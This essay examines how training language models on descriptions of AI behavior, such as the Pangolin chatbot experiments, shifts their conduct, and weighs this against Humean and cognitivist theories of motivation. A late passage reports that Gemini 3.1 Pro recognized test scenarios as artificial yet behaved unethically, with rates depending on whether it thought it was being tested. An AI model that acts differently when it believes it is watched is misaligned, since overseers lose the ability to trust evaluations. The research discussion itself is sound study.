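# How descriptions of AI behavior change what language models do, and whether beliefs alone can motivate them

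## Training on descriptions, and the question about belief and desire

A language model can adopt a behavior after training on statements that some AI system behaves that way, even if the training text contains no examples of the behavior. AI developers now use this effect deliberately to shape how their assistants act. The effect also bears on an old philosophical dispute about whether a belief can motivate action without a desire.

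A developer who wants a model to answer in German would usually collect English questions, pair each with a German reply, and train the model on the pairs. Another method is to train the model on descriptions of the behavior. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences stating that a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, replies in German, then asked them questions in English with a prompt that cast the model as Pangolin. Some of the models answered in German, although the researchers had checked by hand that the sentences contained no examples of the task.

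A demonstration is a training example in which the behavior occurs, while a description states how a system behaves without giving an example. The models had already seen plenty of German, so the description in this case taught them no new skill. It affected when they used that skill, which is why the result looks like a matter of motivation as well as knowledge.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

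Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

Pretraining is this exercise repeated over an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open-source models, lists web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The mix includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, which a model can continue correctly only if it can multiply. Continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires a grasp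 of what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, is generally not yet fit for specific practical uses.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, and then use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own replies and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialized data with some general text mixed in. The stages are not sharply separated. The K2-Horizon developers, for instance,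 introduced data on agentic tasks well before post-training. Each stage starts with the parameters from the previous stage, so what a model learned from documents early on can still influence the finished assistant.

Descriptions can enter at any of these points. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adds them during pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds them after pretraining and before training on demonstrations, using synthetic documents that discuss the model's Model Spec, the developer's statement of how the model should behave. The general technique is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on machine-written articles, posts and stories that treat chosen claims as true. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the claims researchers have implanted this way into facts about the world, facts about the model's own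 situation (its training process, its graders), and claims about how AI systems behave. Here, "descriptions" refers only to the last group.

Anthropic also uses this technique outside experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories are hard to classify. They are written like ordinary documents rather than conversations with a user, and Kutasov and colleagues do not count them as demonstration data. But a story in which an AI accepts being shut down does portray that behavior, unlike a bare statement about the AI.

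In a training step on the description "Pangolin replies in German", the model processes "Pangolin replies in", and the software adjusts the parameters so that "German" becomes more probable as the next word. This step doesn't directly train the model to answer an English question in German. We would expect the model to report Pangolin's habits when asked about them and otherwise behave as before. A theory of why descriptions work has to explain how learning to report a behavior leads the model to adopt it.

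### Facts missing from the prompt

Berglund and colleagues compare three ways a model can arrive at the same German answer. In the first, the prompt contains an instruction to answer in German, and the model follows it. In the second, the model saw the exact question and answer during training and reproduces what it memorized. In the third, one training document states that Pangolin answers in German and another that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin, but the prompt mentions only Latent AI. To answer in German, the model then has to connect the two documents and act on the connection. Berglund and colleagues did not let the model write out any intermediate reasoning, so it had to make the connection inside the network.

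They call this ability out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it a little differently, as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text a model has before it as it answers. In Evans's example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born may answer Camilo José Cela without first writing down the year. This definition emphasizes missing reasoning steps, but for descriptions of behavior the missing facts matter more, because their absence distinguishes this case from obeying an instruction in the prompt.

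Any theory of motivation can explain why an assistant follows an instruction in its prompt. Post-training has made following instructions likely, and whatever that training left in the model can serve as a desire to comply. A description, however, states that some system does a certain thing and makes no request, just like the statement that Paris is in France.

### The Humean theory of motivation

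David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The view that descends from his is probably still the dominant one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). In a standard example, someone can believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and be unmoved by the belief, but if she has the infection and wants to be well, she takes the pill. Here "desire" means any essentially motivating state, including wishes and aversions as well as cravings.

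The theory comes down to three claims:

- Action needs a desire.
- Beliefs and desires are distinct states, and having one never amounts to having the other.
- Belief alone cannot motivate. It cannot move an agent directly, and reasoning from beliefs cannot produce a new desire unless some desire was there to begin with.

The last claim goes further than the others. Someone could accept that every action is motivated by a desire and still think that a belief produced that desire. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu, 2009) rules this out with a separate principle, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. Sinhababu remarks that without this principle, reason looks more like the master of the passions than their slave. Michael Smith's well-known version of the Humean theory has no such principle.

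Anti-Humeans differ in which claim they reject. Some deny that action needs a desire because they think believing it right to keep a promise is enough, by itself, to move the believer to some degree. Others deny it because they think intentions motivate action. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, points out that intentions are under our control in a way that desires are not, yet plausibly motivate us. Those who believe in "besires", single states that are both belief-like and desire-like, deny that beliefs and desires are always distinct.

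May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, explains that rationalists accept that every action needs a desire and that beliefs are not desires. They reject only the claim that a belief cannot generate the desire. May's example, adapted from Stephen Darwall, is Roberta, a student who sees a film about the plight of textile workers, comes to believe that she ought to help, and spends some hours a week on a boycott. Rationalists say that her belief can produce the desire to help without any earlier desire. Sinhababu answers that Roberta already wanted others not to suffer, and that her shock at the film is evidence of this. May replies that Humeans must posit some such desire in every case of this kind, and need to give a reason for thinking it is always there. A similar dispute arises about language models, where it is just as tempting to posit a desire but harder to say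 what would count as evidence for one.

The dispute matters in AI safety because it bears on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at, so a brilliant system and a dim one could both pursue nearly any goal. A critic might object that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that these beliefs would bring certain motives with them. The objection fails if beliefs never motivate on their own, but Bostrom does not rest the thesis on that Humean view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, the thesis could hold because a strong enough standing desire overrides them, because high intelligence does not guarantee that a system acquires them, or because someone could build a system so alien that it has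 nothing much like beliefs and desires. *The Domain of Orthogonality* disagrees, arguing that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Training on descriptions of behavior is of limited help in settling this disagreement. A system comes to believe that Pangolin replies in German because a developer chose documents that say so, not because it is intelligent, and the developer could have chosen others. So even if that belief did motivate by itself, the thesis would lose the support of the Humean view, but the range of possible goals would be as wide as before.

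### The argument from descriptions

Put together, the experiments and the theory suggest an argument against Hume:

1. Training on descriptions adds only a belief to the model.
2. The model's conduct changes.
3. No desire already present in the model accounts for the change.
4. So a belief motivated by itself.

Sinhababu, May and Holton write about human agents, and in these works none of them defends extending their dispute to language models.

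Premise (2) is the easiest to support. Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behavior, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects of such documents without removing them. But one may doubt whether a change of this kind counts as action in the relevant sense. The debate over Hume concerns acts that make sense given something the agent saw in their favor. May contrasts these with a man who turns on every radio he believes to be off, though he sees nothing good in doing so and does not mind silence. His belief affects what he does without making sense of it. A model that answers in German because of some sentences about Pangolin could be a case like his, and then the result would be little evidence about motivation either way.

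The key word in premise (1) is "only". Training might add less than a belief, such as a habit of producing certain words in certain settings, or it might add a belief and something else. Premise (3) is hard to establish because it claims that a network lacks something. The prompts in the German experiment also cued the models to answer as the chatbot, so a Humean has an obvious place to look for the missing motive. A Humean could reject (3) too easily by calling whatever produced the German reply a desire. Holton warns against this move in the human case, because if anything that gets an agent to act counts as a desire, the Humean theory is true by definition and no experiment could test it. A Humean who rejects (3) should be able to say what the desire is for and what else it would lead the model to do.

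The conclusion would also be stranger than the one most anti-Humeans defend. Their examples are beliefs about what is right or, as in *Belief and Motivation* (2013), about what one has most reason to do. "Pangolin replies in German" is a plain empirical belief, the sort that even a rationalist expects not to motivate people by itself. How much the conclusion would damage the Humean theory depends on the version. Some Humeans regard the theory as a conceptual truth about every possible agent, and one real counterexample in a machine would refute them. Sinhababu claims only that it holds for human beings and thinks it is not a necessary truth, so a language model with a different psychology would not refute that version.

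There are four main ways to read the experiments, and they part over the premises.

- The description becomes an intention, on the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. This reading accepts (2) and (3) and rejects (1), because training has added an intention and not a mere belief. If an intention is nothing more than a belief of a special kind, though, the reading accepts (1) as well and arrives at (4).
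- The description becomes a besire, which reports what the model does and also directs it. This accepts (2) and (3), and rejects (1) on the ground that the new state was never just a belief.
- The description becomes a plain belief, and it serves a standing desire to predict text that the model has had since pretraining. This accepts (1) and (2) and rejects (3), which leaves the Humean theory intact.
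- The description informs the portrayal of a character with desires of its own. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant, the figure whom users normally meet, as such a character, and count documents about it as evidence that the language model draws on in portraying it. This reading accepts (2), and accepts (1) so long as the documents change only what the language model has learned about the character. It rejects (3), since the character's desires help to explain the conduct. If the documents also change what the character wants, (1) goes too.

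## The first experiments in which descriptions alone changed behavior

The effect these readings try to explain was weak when Berglund and colleagues first measured it in 2023, and it appeared only after they changed how they prepared the training text. The results were patchy, and models did not reliably start speaking German after reading one sentence about Pangolin. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits Berglund's team with introducing out-of-context reasoning, although the team took the phrase "out-of-context" from slightly earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

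### Seven chatbots and no examples

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, and gave each a one-sentence description. Aardvark responds to the name of a country with that country's international calling code, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". After training a model on the descriptions, they tested it on 100 questions per chatbot. A typical test prompt presented "What's the weather like?" as an input to Pangolin and ended with "Pangolin:" for the model to continue. The prompt did not include a description of Pangolin's task.

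The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-1. All were base models, so a desire to comply acquired in post-training cannot explain the results, but a desire to predict text could. A model that has learned that Pangolin replies in German should predict German when it continues a line that begins with Pangolin's name.

The first attempt failed. Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. They tried up to five passes through the data in case the model needed more repetition to learn the facts, but five passes did worse than one. The best average score over the seven chatbots was 6%, against 2% for the same model without the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

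The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, so that "The Pangolin AI replies in German" also appeared as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". With these paraphrases alone, accuracy rose to 17%.

Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations, but none of the seven tasks in the test. They described three extra chatbots and included 50 examples of each one's behavior. In these examples, the chatbot first reasons that, as a French-speaking model, it must respond in French, and then does so. A model could learn from them that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior. The largest GPT-3 reached 37% with both paraphrases and demonstrations, but about 0% with demonstrations alone. The 17% it reached without demonstrations is the better measure of whether descriptions alone can change behavior, because the 37% also reflects examples of other chatbots acting on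 their descriptions.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3 with both paraphrases and extra demonstrations:

| Chatbot | Described behavior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always gives the same sentence about being helpful | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | States the sentiment of a text | 10% |
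| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
| Pangolin | Replies in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

The largest model failed completely on the best-known example of the effect under the standard prompt. The smaller LLaMA-7B responded in German 9% of the time, and GPT-3 models did better with other prompts. The largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the prompt format.

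Quokka's perfect score is not very impressive either. The descriptions contain the exact sentence Quokka has to produce, so a model could pass by associating the name with that sentence. A commenter on *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the team's forum post about the work, raised this objection to the smaller models' results. The team answered that the second-smallest GPT-3 still did better than the smallest on a second set of tasks that excluded Quokka's, which suggested something beyond the simplest kind of association.

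The Aardvark result is harder to dismiss, since no description contains Australia's calling code. But *Some quick follow up experiments to Taken out of context*, a forum post from a researcher who reran the setup, points out that a model can get there in two easy steps. The model strongly associates the chatbot's name with the phrase "calling code", and once it writes that phrase in its reply, it can fill in the number from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues had checked ten replies per task and found no model reciting its description first, but their scoring accepted replies that mentioned the task before answering. When only direct answers counted, accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt restored accuracy to about its earlier level, so the models may not have known which format the test required.

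### When the model has to join two facts

In the harder version, the Latent AI test, the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or a distinctive technical feature, so the prompt shared no keywords with the document about German. Berglund and colleagues added 200 paraphrased documents per chatbot that linked its name to its maker or feature, none of which mentioned the task.

The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%. Models scored close to zero on most tasks and did best at answering in German, the task they had failed in the easier test. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered in German on the majority of test questions. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, and it is hard to see how a simple association between words in the prompt and words in one training document could produce it. This shows that a model can combine two learned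 facts and act on the result, but because it is one task under one prompt format, it doesn't show that models did so regularly.

### Descriptions in conflict with demonstrations

In these experiments, no training example showed Pangolin answering in English, so no demonstrations contradicted the descriptions. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) studied what happens when demonstrations and descriptions conflict.

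The researchers trained Llama-2 7B Chat, a small post-trained model from Meta, on example conversations in which the assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to give advice about body parts. The training data also included statements, in 200 phrasings, that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts that never appeared in the example conversations. The model would refuse to discuss these body parts if it generalized from the examples, and would help if it generalized from the statements.

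The example conversations began every piece of advice with "Sure" and every refusal with "Sorry", so Meinke and Evans compared the probabilities of those two words. Their measure is

effect = s × [ln(p₁(Sure) / p₁(Sorry)) − ln(p₀(Sure) / p₀(Sorry))]

where p₁ is the probability after training on demonstrations and descriptions, p₀ is the probability after training on demonstrations alone, and s is +1 when the description favors answering and −1 when it favors refusing. (They included some descriptions of the second sort for balance.) A positive effect means that the descriptions moved the model in the direction they described. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm unit for odds.

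Over 20 training runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to raising the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. That slightly overstates it, since 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises 1% to just under 2%. The effect was real, but the model still refused almost every time, and Meinke and Evans themselves say the effect had little practical consequence.

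The statements in the medical experiment concern what chatbots *should* do, so they are closer to instructions than "Pangolin replies in German" is, which complicates using this result against Hume. Meinke and Evans's other two experiments avoid the problem, but only because they have nothing to do with the behavior of AI systems. In one, the model wrote short profiles of teachers from various countries. In the demonstrations, 80% of European teachers were male and 80% of African teachers were female, or the reverse. The descriptions said that almost all teachers in a country missing from the demonstrations were of the gender that this pattern made unlikely. In the other experiment, the model wrote weather reports that grew rainier from January to October, and the descriptions said that November was sunny and December rainy, or the other way round.

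The descriptions shifted the output in both the weather and the medical experiments. The weather effect was 0.34 nats, enough to move a 20% chance of rain to 26%, though a variant with alternating sunny and rainy years showed no effect. The model had learned something about December and wrote its reports accordingly, so the shift can be explained without a wish for rain. The similar shift in the medical experiment could have the same explanation, in which case it doesn't support the idea that a belief can motivate by itself.

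Meinke and Evans also tested whether the models were only matching words. A description that mentions Italy and "female" together might make "Female" more likely after "Italy" even if the model understood nothing. They balanced phrasings such as "female" and "not male" from the start, then reduced the word overlap between descriptions and prompts in several ways. For the largest GPT-3, the original effect was 0.52 nats. It fell to 0.31 when the prompt named the capital instead of the country, to 0.35 when the descriptions used "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", and to 0.22 when they mentioned only the country's large cities. The effect stayed positive in each case, so shared words may account for some of it but not all.

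### Whether larger models respond more

Both teams tested the four sizes of GPT-3 but reached different conclusions about scale. The table shows the accuracy with paraphrases and extra demonstrations next to the effect of descriptions on the teacher profiles.

| Parameters in GPT-3 model | Accuracy, Berglund and colleagues | Effect in nats, Meinke and Evans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 0.31 |
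| 1.3 billion | 14% | 0.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 0.36 |
| 175 billion | 37% | 0.52 |

Accuracy nearly quadruples from top to bottom. The effect on teacher profiles also rises overall, but Meinke and Evans had expected a much larger effect from a model over 400 times larger, and they concluded that there was no clear trend. Llama-2 models showed larger effects than any GPT-3 model, but the effect was smaller at 13 billion parameters (0.99 nats) than at 7 billion (1.46 nats). If the demonstrations alone gave a 20% chance of the described gender, 0.52 nats would raise it to about 30% and 1.46 nats to about 52%. A model that fully followed the descriptions would give that gender a chance of around 90%.

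One likely reason for the disagreement is that accuracy on the chatbot tasks also depends on skill. Berglund and colleagues found that small models did worse on these tasks even when the instruction was in the prompt, so much of the rise with scale may come from larger models being better at finding antonyms and recalling calling codes. Choosing between "Male" and "Female" takes no skill, so the teacher experiment comes closer to isolating the influence of the description. Greater capability also may not make a model respond more to descriptions. In the follow-up post, GPT-3.5, a newer OpenAI model, did no better than GPT-3 in the same setup, although the post's author thought more tuning might have helped.

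### Why paraphrase might matter

Berglund and colleagues measured a large difference between 300 copies and 300 paraphrases but did not establish why. They tried paraphrases to mimic ordinary pretraining data, in which a fact appears many times in different words.

The best evidence on the mechanism comes from a study of how models learn facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. That rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with varied wording and shuffled order.

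Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal state at a given point in the text. In models that had seen a single biography of each person, a probe placed near the start, before most of the facts, could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time. Probes could identify the employer just before the text mentioned it. The model had learned something like "born on this date, studied at this university, therefore works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, probes could identify nearly all the facts almost as soon as the name had appeared.

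This suggests an explanation for the Pangolin result. A model trained on three hundred copies of one sentence may learn to complete that sentence, while a model trained on three hundred different sentences may learn to associate the name with the behavior, and so produce the behavior even when the test prompt looks like none of them. Other studies of how models learn facts fit this explanation. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) found that accuracy on new facts rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generalized better from small training sets when researchers added inferences drawn from the same documents.

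But these studies measured answers to questions, and a model can know what Pangolin does without doing it. Berglund and colleagues tested the two separately. Even their smallest models learned to state the descriptions about as well as the largest when asked in a form they had not seen in training, but they acted on the descriptions far less than the largest did. Paraphrase may therefore explain how a model comes to have a usable fact about Pangolin, but not how it gets from that fact to replying in German, and the argument about belief and desire depends on that step.

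It is also unclear why the paraphrases help. In the forum discussion, the team said they had not tested whether the variety itself helps or only a few especially effective sentences do, and guessed that repeating the best twenty or so might work better than using all 300. The follow-up post reports that adding more unusual rewrites, some written as poems or reports, raised the score on the German task from 0% to 20% and on the calling-code task by about 70 points. Scores on several other tasks did not change, and a further batch of rewrites brought no more improvement. Researchers have still kept the practice of varying the training text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists varied document types, scenarios and framings among the standard ingredients of such training sets, and *AuditBench* (2026) uses 40,000 synthetic documents for each behavior it describes.

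### What a weak effect can still do

A description that doesn't visibly change a model's behavior may still make the behavior easier to train in later. Berglund and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA-7B on the same set of descriptions, except that one copy's set left out those of Pangolin. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on prompts asking how Pangolin would respond to requests for movie reviews. A review earned up to one point for positive sentiment and ten points for being in German, though the prompts never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, the copy trained on Pangolin's descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time, while the other never learned to reply in German.

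Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, saw something similar in GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model. They trained it on descriptions of three chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Axolotl, which answers in words beginning with vowels. They then trained it in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, half the words in its replies began with a vowel. A copy that hadn't been trained on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that level. The descriptions did not speed up learning in the smaller GPT-4o mini. Imran and colleagues also showed GPT-4o a few German replies as if they were its own and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. The same test failed for the other two chatbots.

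These early studies leave many questions open. Most of the models were weak by current standards, and the tasks were trivial and familiar from pretraining. The follow-up post tried less familiar tasks, such as replying with a much larger number than the one in the question, and found the effect in only some of them. In other experiments, Berglund and colleagues studied whether models learn which sources to trust, but they tested only what the models reported, not how the models behaved.

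The largest gap in these experiments is that the model may not have taken the descriptions to be about itself. A model can play seven chatbots in turn without taking itself to be any of them, and the team agreed in the forum discussion that they had not tested whether a model has a sense of itself. Work in 2025 and 2026 repeated the effect in assistants trained on documents about themselves. The method is now routine enough that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it to give a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a chosen behavior for study.

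## The view that an enacted self-description is an intention

A nervous speaker who tends to slip into German might say "I'm going to answer in German" as a forecast, to warn listeners, while a teacher whose class needs practice might say it to announce a decision. Some philosophers think the teacher's decision is as much a belief as the nervous speaker's forecast. If they are right, a model that learns "I answer in German" and then does so may have acquired an intention simply by acquiring a belief.

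Their view is called cognitivism about intention, and the first of the four readings rests on it. Cognitivists developed it to explain human action. Applying it to language models extends it beyond anything they discuss in the works below.

### Why an intention might be a belief

Much of the modern discussion starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Someone who is deliberately pumping water into a cistern doesn't have to watch her arms or infer from clues that she is pumping. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. She noticed that one sentence can express two attitudes. "I am going to fail this exam" is an estimate if the speaker thinks she hasn't studied enough, and an intention if she means to fail. If she passes, she misjudged her chances in the first case, while in the second, where she absent-mindedly wrote the right answers, the mistake lies in what she did.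 Anscombe inspired cognitivism, but it is unclear whether she was a cognitivist herself, because she may have thought that intention contrasts with belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes.

The arguments for the view appeal to how people talk and plan. Paul Grice observed that it is odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not." Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, describe a man whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding. He normally answers by considering whether he would enjoy it and what the trip would cost, rather than estimating the odds that he will turn up. Someone who intends to be in Paris in February arranges to meet friends there, which would make little sense if she thought it an open question whether she would go. Merely wanting to be in Paris doesn't commit her to such plans. Marušić and Schwenkler concede that other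 theories can explain each of these facts, and argue only that theirs does so most simply.

Cognitivists disagree about what makes a belief an intention:

- Gilbert Harman first identified intentions with the conclusions of practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do. But people seem able to intend things for no particular reason, and he later defined an intention by its effects, as a belief about one's own action with the power to guide and motivate that action.
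- Kieran Setiya holds a similar view, in which the belief also covers one's reason for acting.
- David Velleman defined an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that arises from a desire for it to come true and that represents itself as such.
- For Marušić and Schwenkler, an intention is a belief held on the basis of practical reasoning, and nothing more.

### How a belief can come true by being held

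Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, defines a belief that p as self-fulfilling, for a given person in a given context, if p would be true were she to believe it, and would be true because she believed it. The second condition rules out beliefs that merely track the facts. Someone with good eyesight may believe that it's raining only when it is, but her belief doesn't cause the rain. The context matters because confidence may enable a tennis player to beat a slightly better opponent but not a champion.

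On Velleman's account, the teacher's intention to answer in German could form like this:

1. She hasn't yet settled which language to use. No evidence available to her decides the matter, because it depends partly on what she comes to think.
2. She sees something in favor of German, namely that the class needs practice.
3. She comes to believe that she will answer in German.
4. She also wants to understand her own conduct. Having expected German, she would find it puzzling to hear herself speak English, so the expectation inclines her toward German.
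5. She answers in German, and the belief is true.

At step 3 she believes something that she did not have enough evidence for beforehand. Harman and Velleman think this is permissible if she knows that the belief will be true and that she will have enough evidence once she holds it. Her evidence is then that she expects to answer in German and that such expectations usually lead her to act.

Step 4 is the distinctive part of Velleman's theory. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) argues that people have a motive to do what makes sense to them. A man who thinks of himself as interested in jazz can go to nightclubs partly because that interest would make sense of his going. A self-image is therefore partly self-fulfilling. Thinking that he is interested in jazz may help make him so, though thinking that he is Napoleon will not make him Napoleon. Velleman also discusses the psychologist Prescott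 Lecky's example of a pupil who keeps misspelling words because he once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller. Psychologists have looked for such effects in people, with mixed results.

Antill points out a puzzle about beliefs of this kind. If the teacher will be right whichever language she expects to use, evidence gives her no reason to expect one over the other. Antill answers that she should believe whatever would be best if true. The reason in favor of German is that using it would be good for the class, not that the belief would be pleasant or useful to have. Marušić and Schwenkler likewise insist that an intention is justified by the worth of the act, not by the worth of believing in it.

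### The same steps in a language model

Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that say "I answer in German", and the model takes "I" to refer to itself. The statement is false when training begins. Training makes the model more likely to produce the statement and, for reasons that are still unclear, to answer English questions in German. Once the model does answer in German, the statement is true. This meets Antill's definition, provided that the model stored the statement as a belief and that its German answers depend on that belief.

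But the model forms its belief differently. It learned that it answers in German from documents describing it that way, and nothing in that process corresponds to the teacher's second step, in which she sees a point in speaking German. The documents are a kind of testimony, and by Marušić and Schwenkler's standard, a belief based on testimony is an estimate, even when the testimony causes the behavior it describes.

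Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that language models are self-predictors, which would bring them closer to Velleman's picture. Their argument begins with strategic games. A chess player who has left a piece undefended makes her next move quickly so as not to alert her opponent, which requires her to model what her opponent thinks of her. Training a model to satisfy users gives it a similar incentive to model what they expect of it, so its picture of the world comes to include itself. Developers also connect models to tools, so a model's outputs can change the world it is predicting. An accurate predictor in that position should learn to anticipate its own actions.

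The argument defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor expects to come true, but only through the predictor's own actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, while "the sun will rise" isn't, because that will happen whatever the predictor does. Neither definition includes a reward or a utility function.

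The main evidence is the behavior of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, in tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognized that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway, and how often it misbehaved depended on what kind of situation it thought it was in. A model that continues whatever scenario seems most coherent would behave this way, since misconduct fits a puzzle or a simulation. But so would a model that wants to please the experimenters and thinks they expect misconduct, so these results don't distinguish a pure predictor from an agent with desires.

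The definitions are also both too broad and too narrow. "I will be hydrated" becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it, so it counts as an action as well as a goal. Proponents acknowledge this and propose to count only a small subset of such beliefs as actions. They also admit that a future Olympic champion probably doesn't expect a medal when she starts out, so winning one is not yet her goal by their definition. They tentatively answer that she has a built-in bias toward believing she will win, strong enough that her other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit that belief. But a bias with that effect looks much like a desire.

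### Whether a trained-in description does the work of an intention

A description that a developer installed could still be an intention. People adopt plans at other people's suggestion, and Marušić and Schwenkler don't require conscious deliberation. Their test is whether Anscombe's question "Why?" applies, meaning a request for the action's point, not its causes. The teacher can answer that the class needs practice. The developer presumably had a reason for wanting German replies, but the model may have none. It could produce a plausible reason on request, but that would be weak evidence that the reason supported the belief all along. Documents that explain why a behavior is worthwhile might be more likely to give the model an intention than documents that only describe the behavior, since the model would at least have learned something that could serve as its reason.

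Lecky's poor speller is in a similar position. He got the description from other people, and if Lecky is right it affects what he writes, but few of us would say that he intends to misspell.

Evidence also affects intentions and forecasts differently. If someone predicts that she will finish a marathon and then learns that most runners with her training drop out, she should lower her estimate. If she intends to finish, she can respond by training harder. Marušić and Schwenkler treat this as a mark of practical belief. Researchers could test for it by telling a model trained on "I answer in German" that it has replied in English to nine of the last ten questions. If the model is only forecasting, it should then expect more English, and if its expectations drive its replies, it should produce more. If it has an intention, it should treat the nine replies as lapses and keep trying to answer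 in German. Researchers could also give the model a reason not to use German, such as that the user can't read it, and check whether it drops the plan.

An intention also organizes other behavior. In Michael Bratman's account, intentions are elements of plans. We tend not to reconsider them, we look for means of carrying them out, and we try to keep them consistent with our other intentions and beliefs. A model that intended to deliver a report in German might search for German sources and choose a German spell-checker before writing it, whereas a mere tendency to produce German would show up only in the final text. The early experiments tested only short replies, so they can't distinguish an intention from a tendency.

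The rates of German replies don't suggest an intention either. To intend something is to have settled on doing it, and an agent who had settled on speaking German would usually speak it. The models cast as Pangolin often didn't, and their occasional German replies look more like the effect of a faint expectation.

### Objections to cognitivism, and what they mean for models

Bratman objects that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. He intends to stop at the bookstore on his way home, but he knows he may go into autopilot on his bicycle and ride past. Some cognitivists reply that he intends only to try, although it isn't clear that he believes he will even try. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the intention has an unspoken condition. He intends to stop unless his attention lapses, and he believes that he will stop unless it does. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*,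 suggests that beliefs and intentions can both be partial. This may not apply to a model that gives German a 20% chance, because Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish a weak belief from a numerical degree of confidence, and a language model outputs numerical probabilities.

The insomniac raises more problems for the intention reading of the experiments. He believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman can explain why, because on his account an intention has to arise from a desire for the expectation to come true, and the insomniac would much rather sleep. Marušić and Schwenkler also exclude his belief, because he doesn't hold it on the basis of practical reasoning. The self-predictor argument has no such restriction, and by its first definition "I will lie awake" is an action.

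A model trained on descriptions resembles the insomniac more than the teacher. Training on the documents gave it the expectation but did not require it to want the expectation fulfilled or to see anything good in fulfilling it. Its state would be an intention in Velleman's sense only if it also had a desire that favored German.

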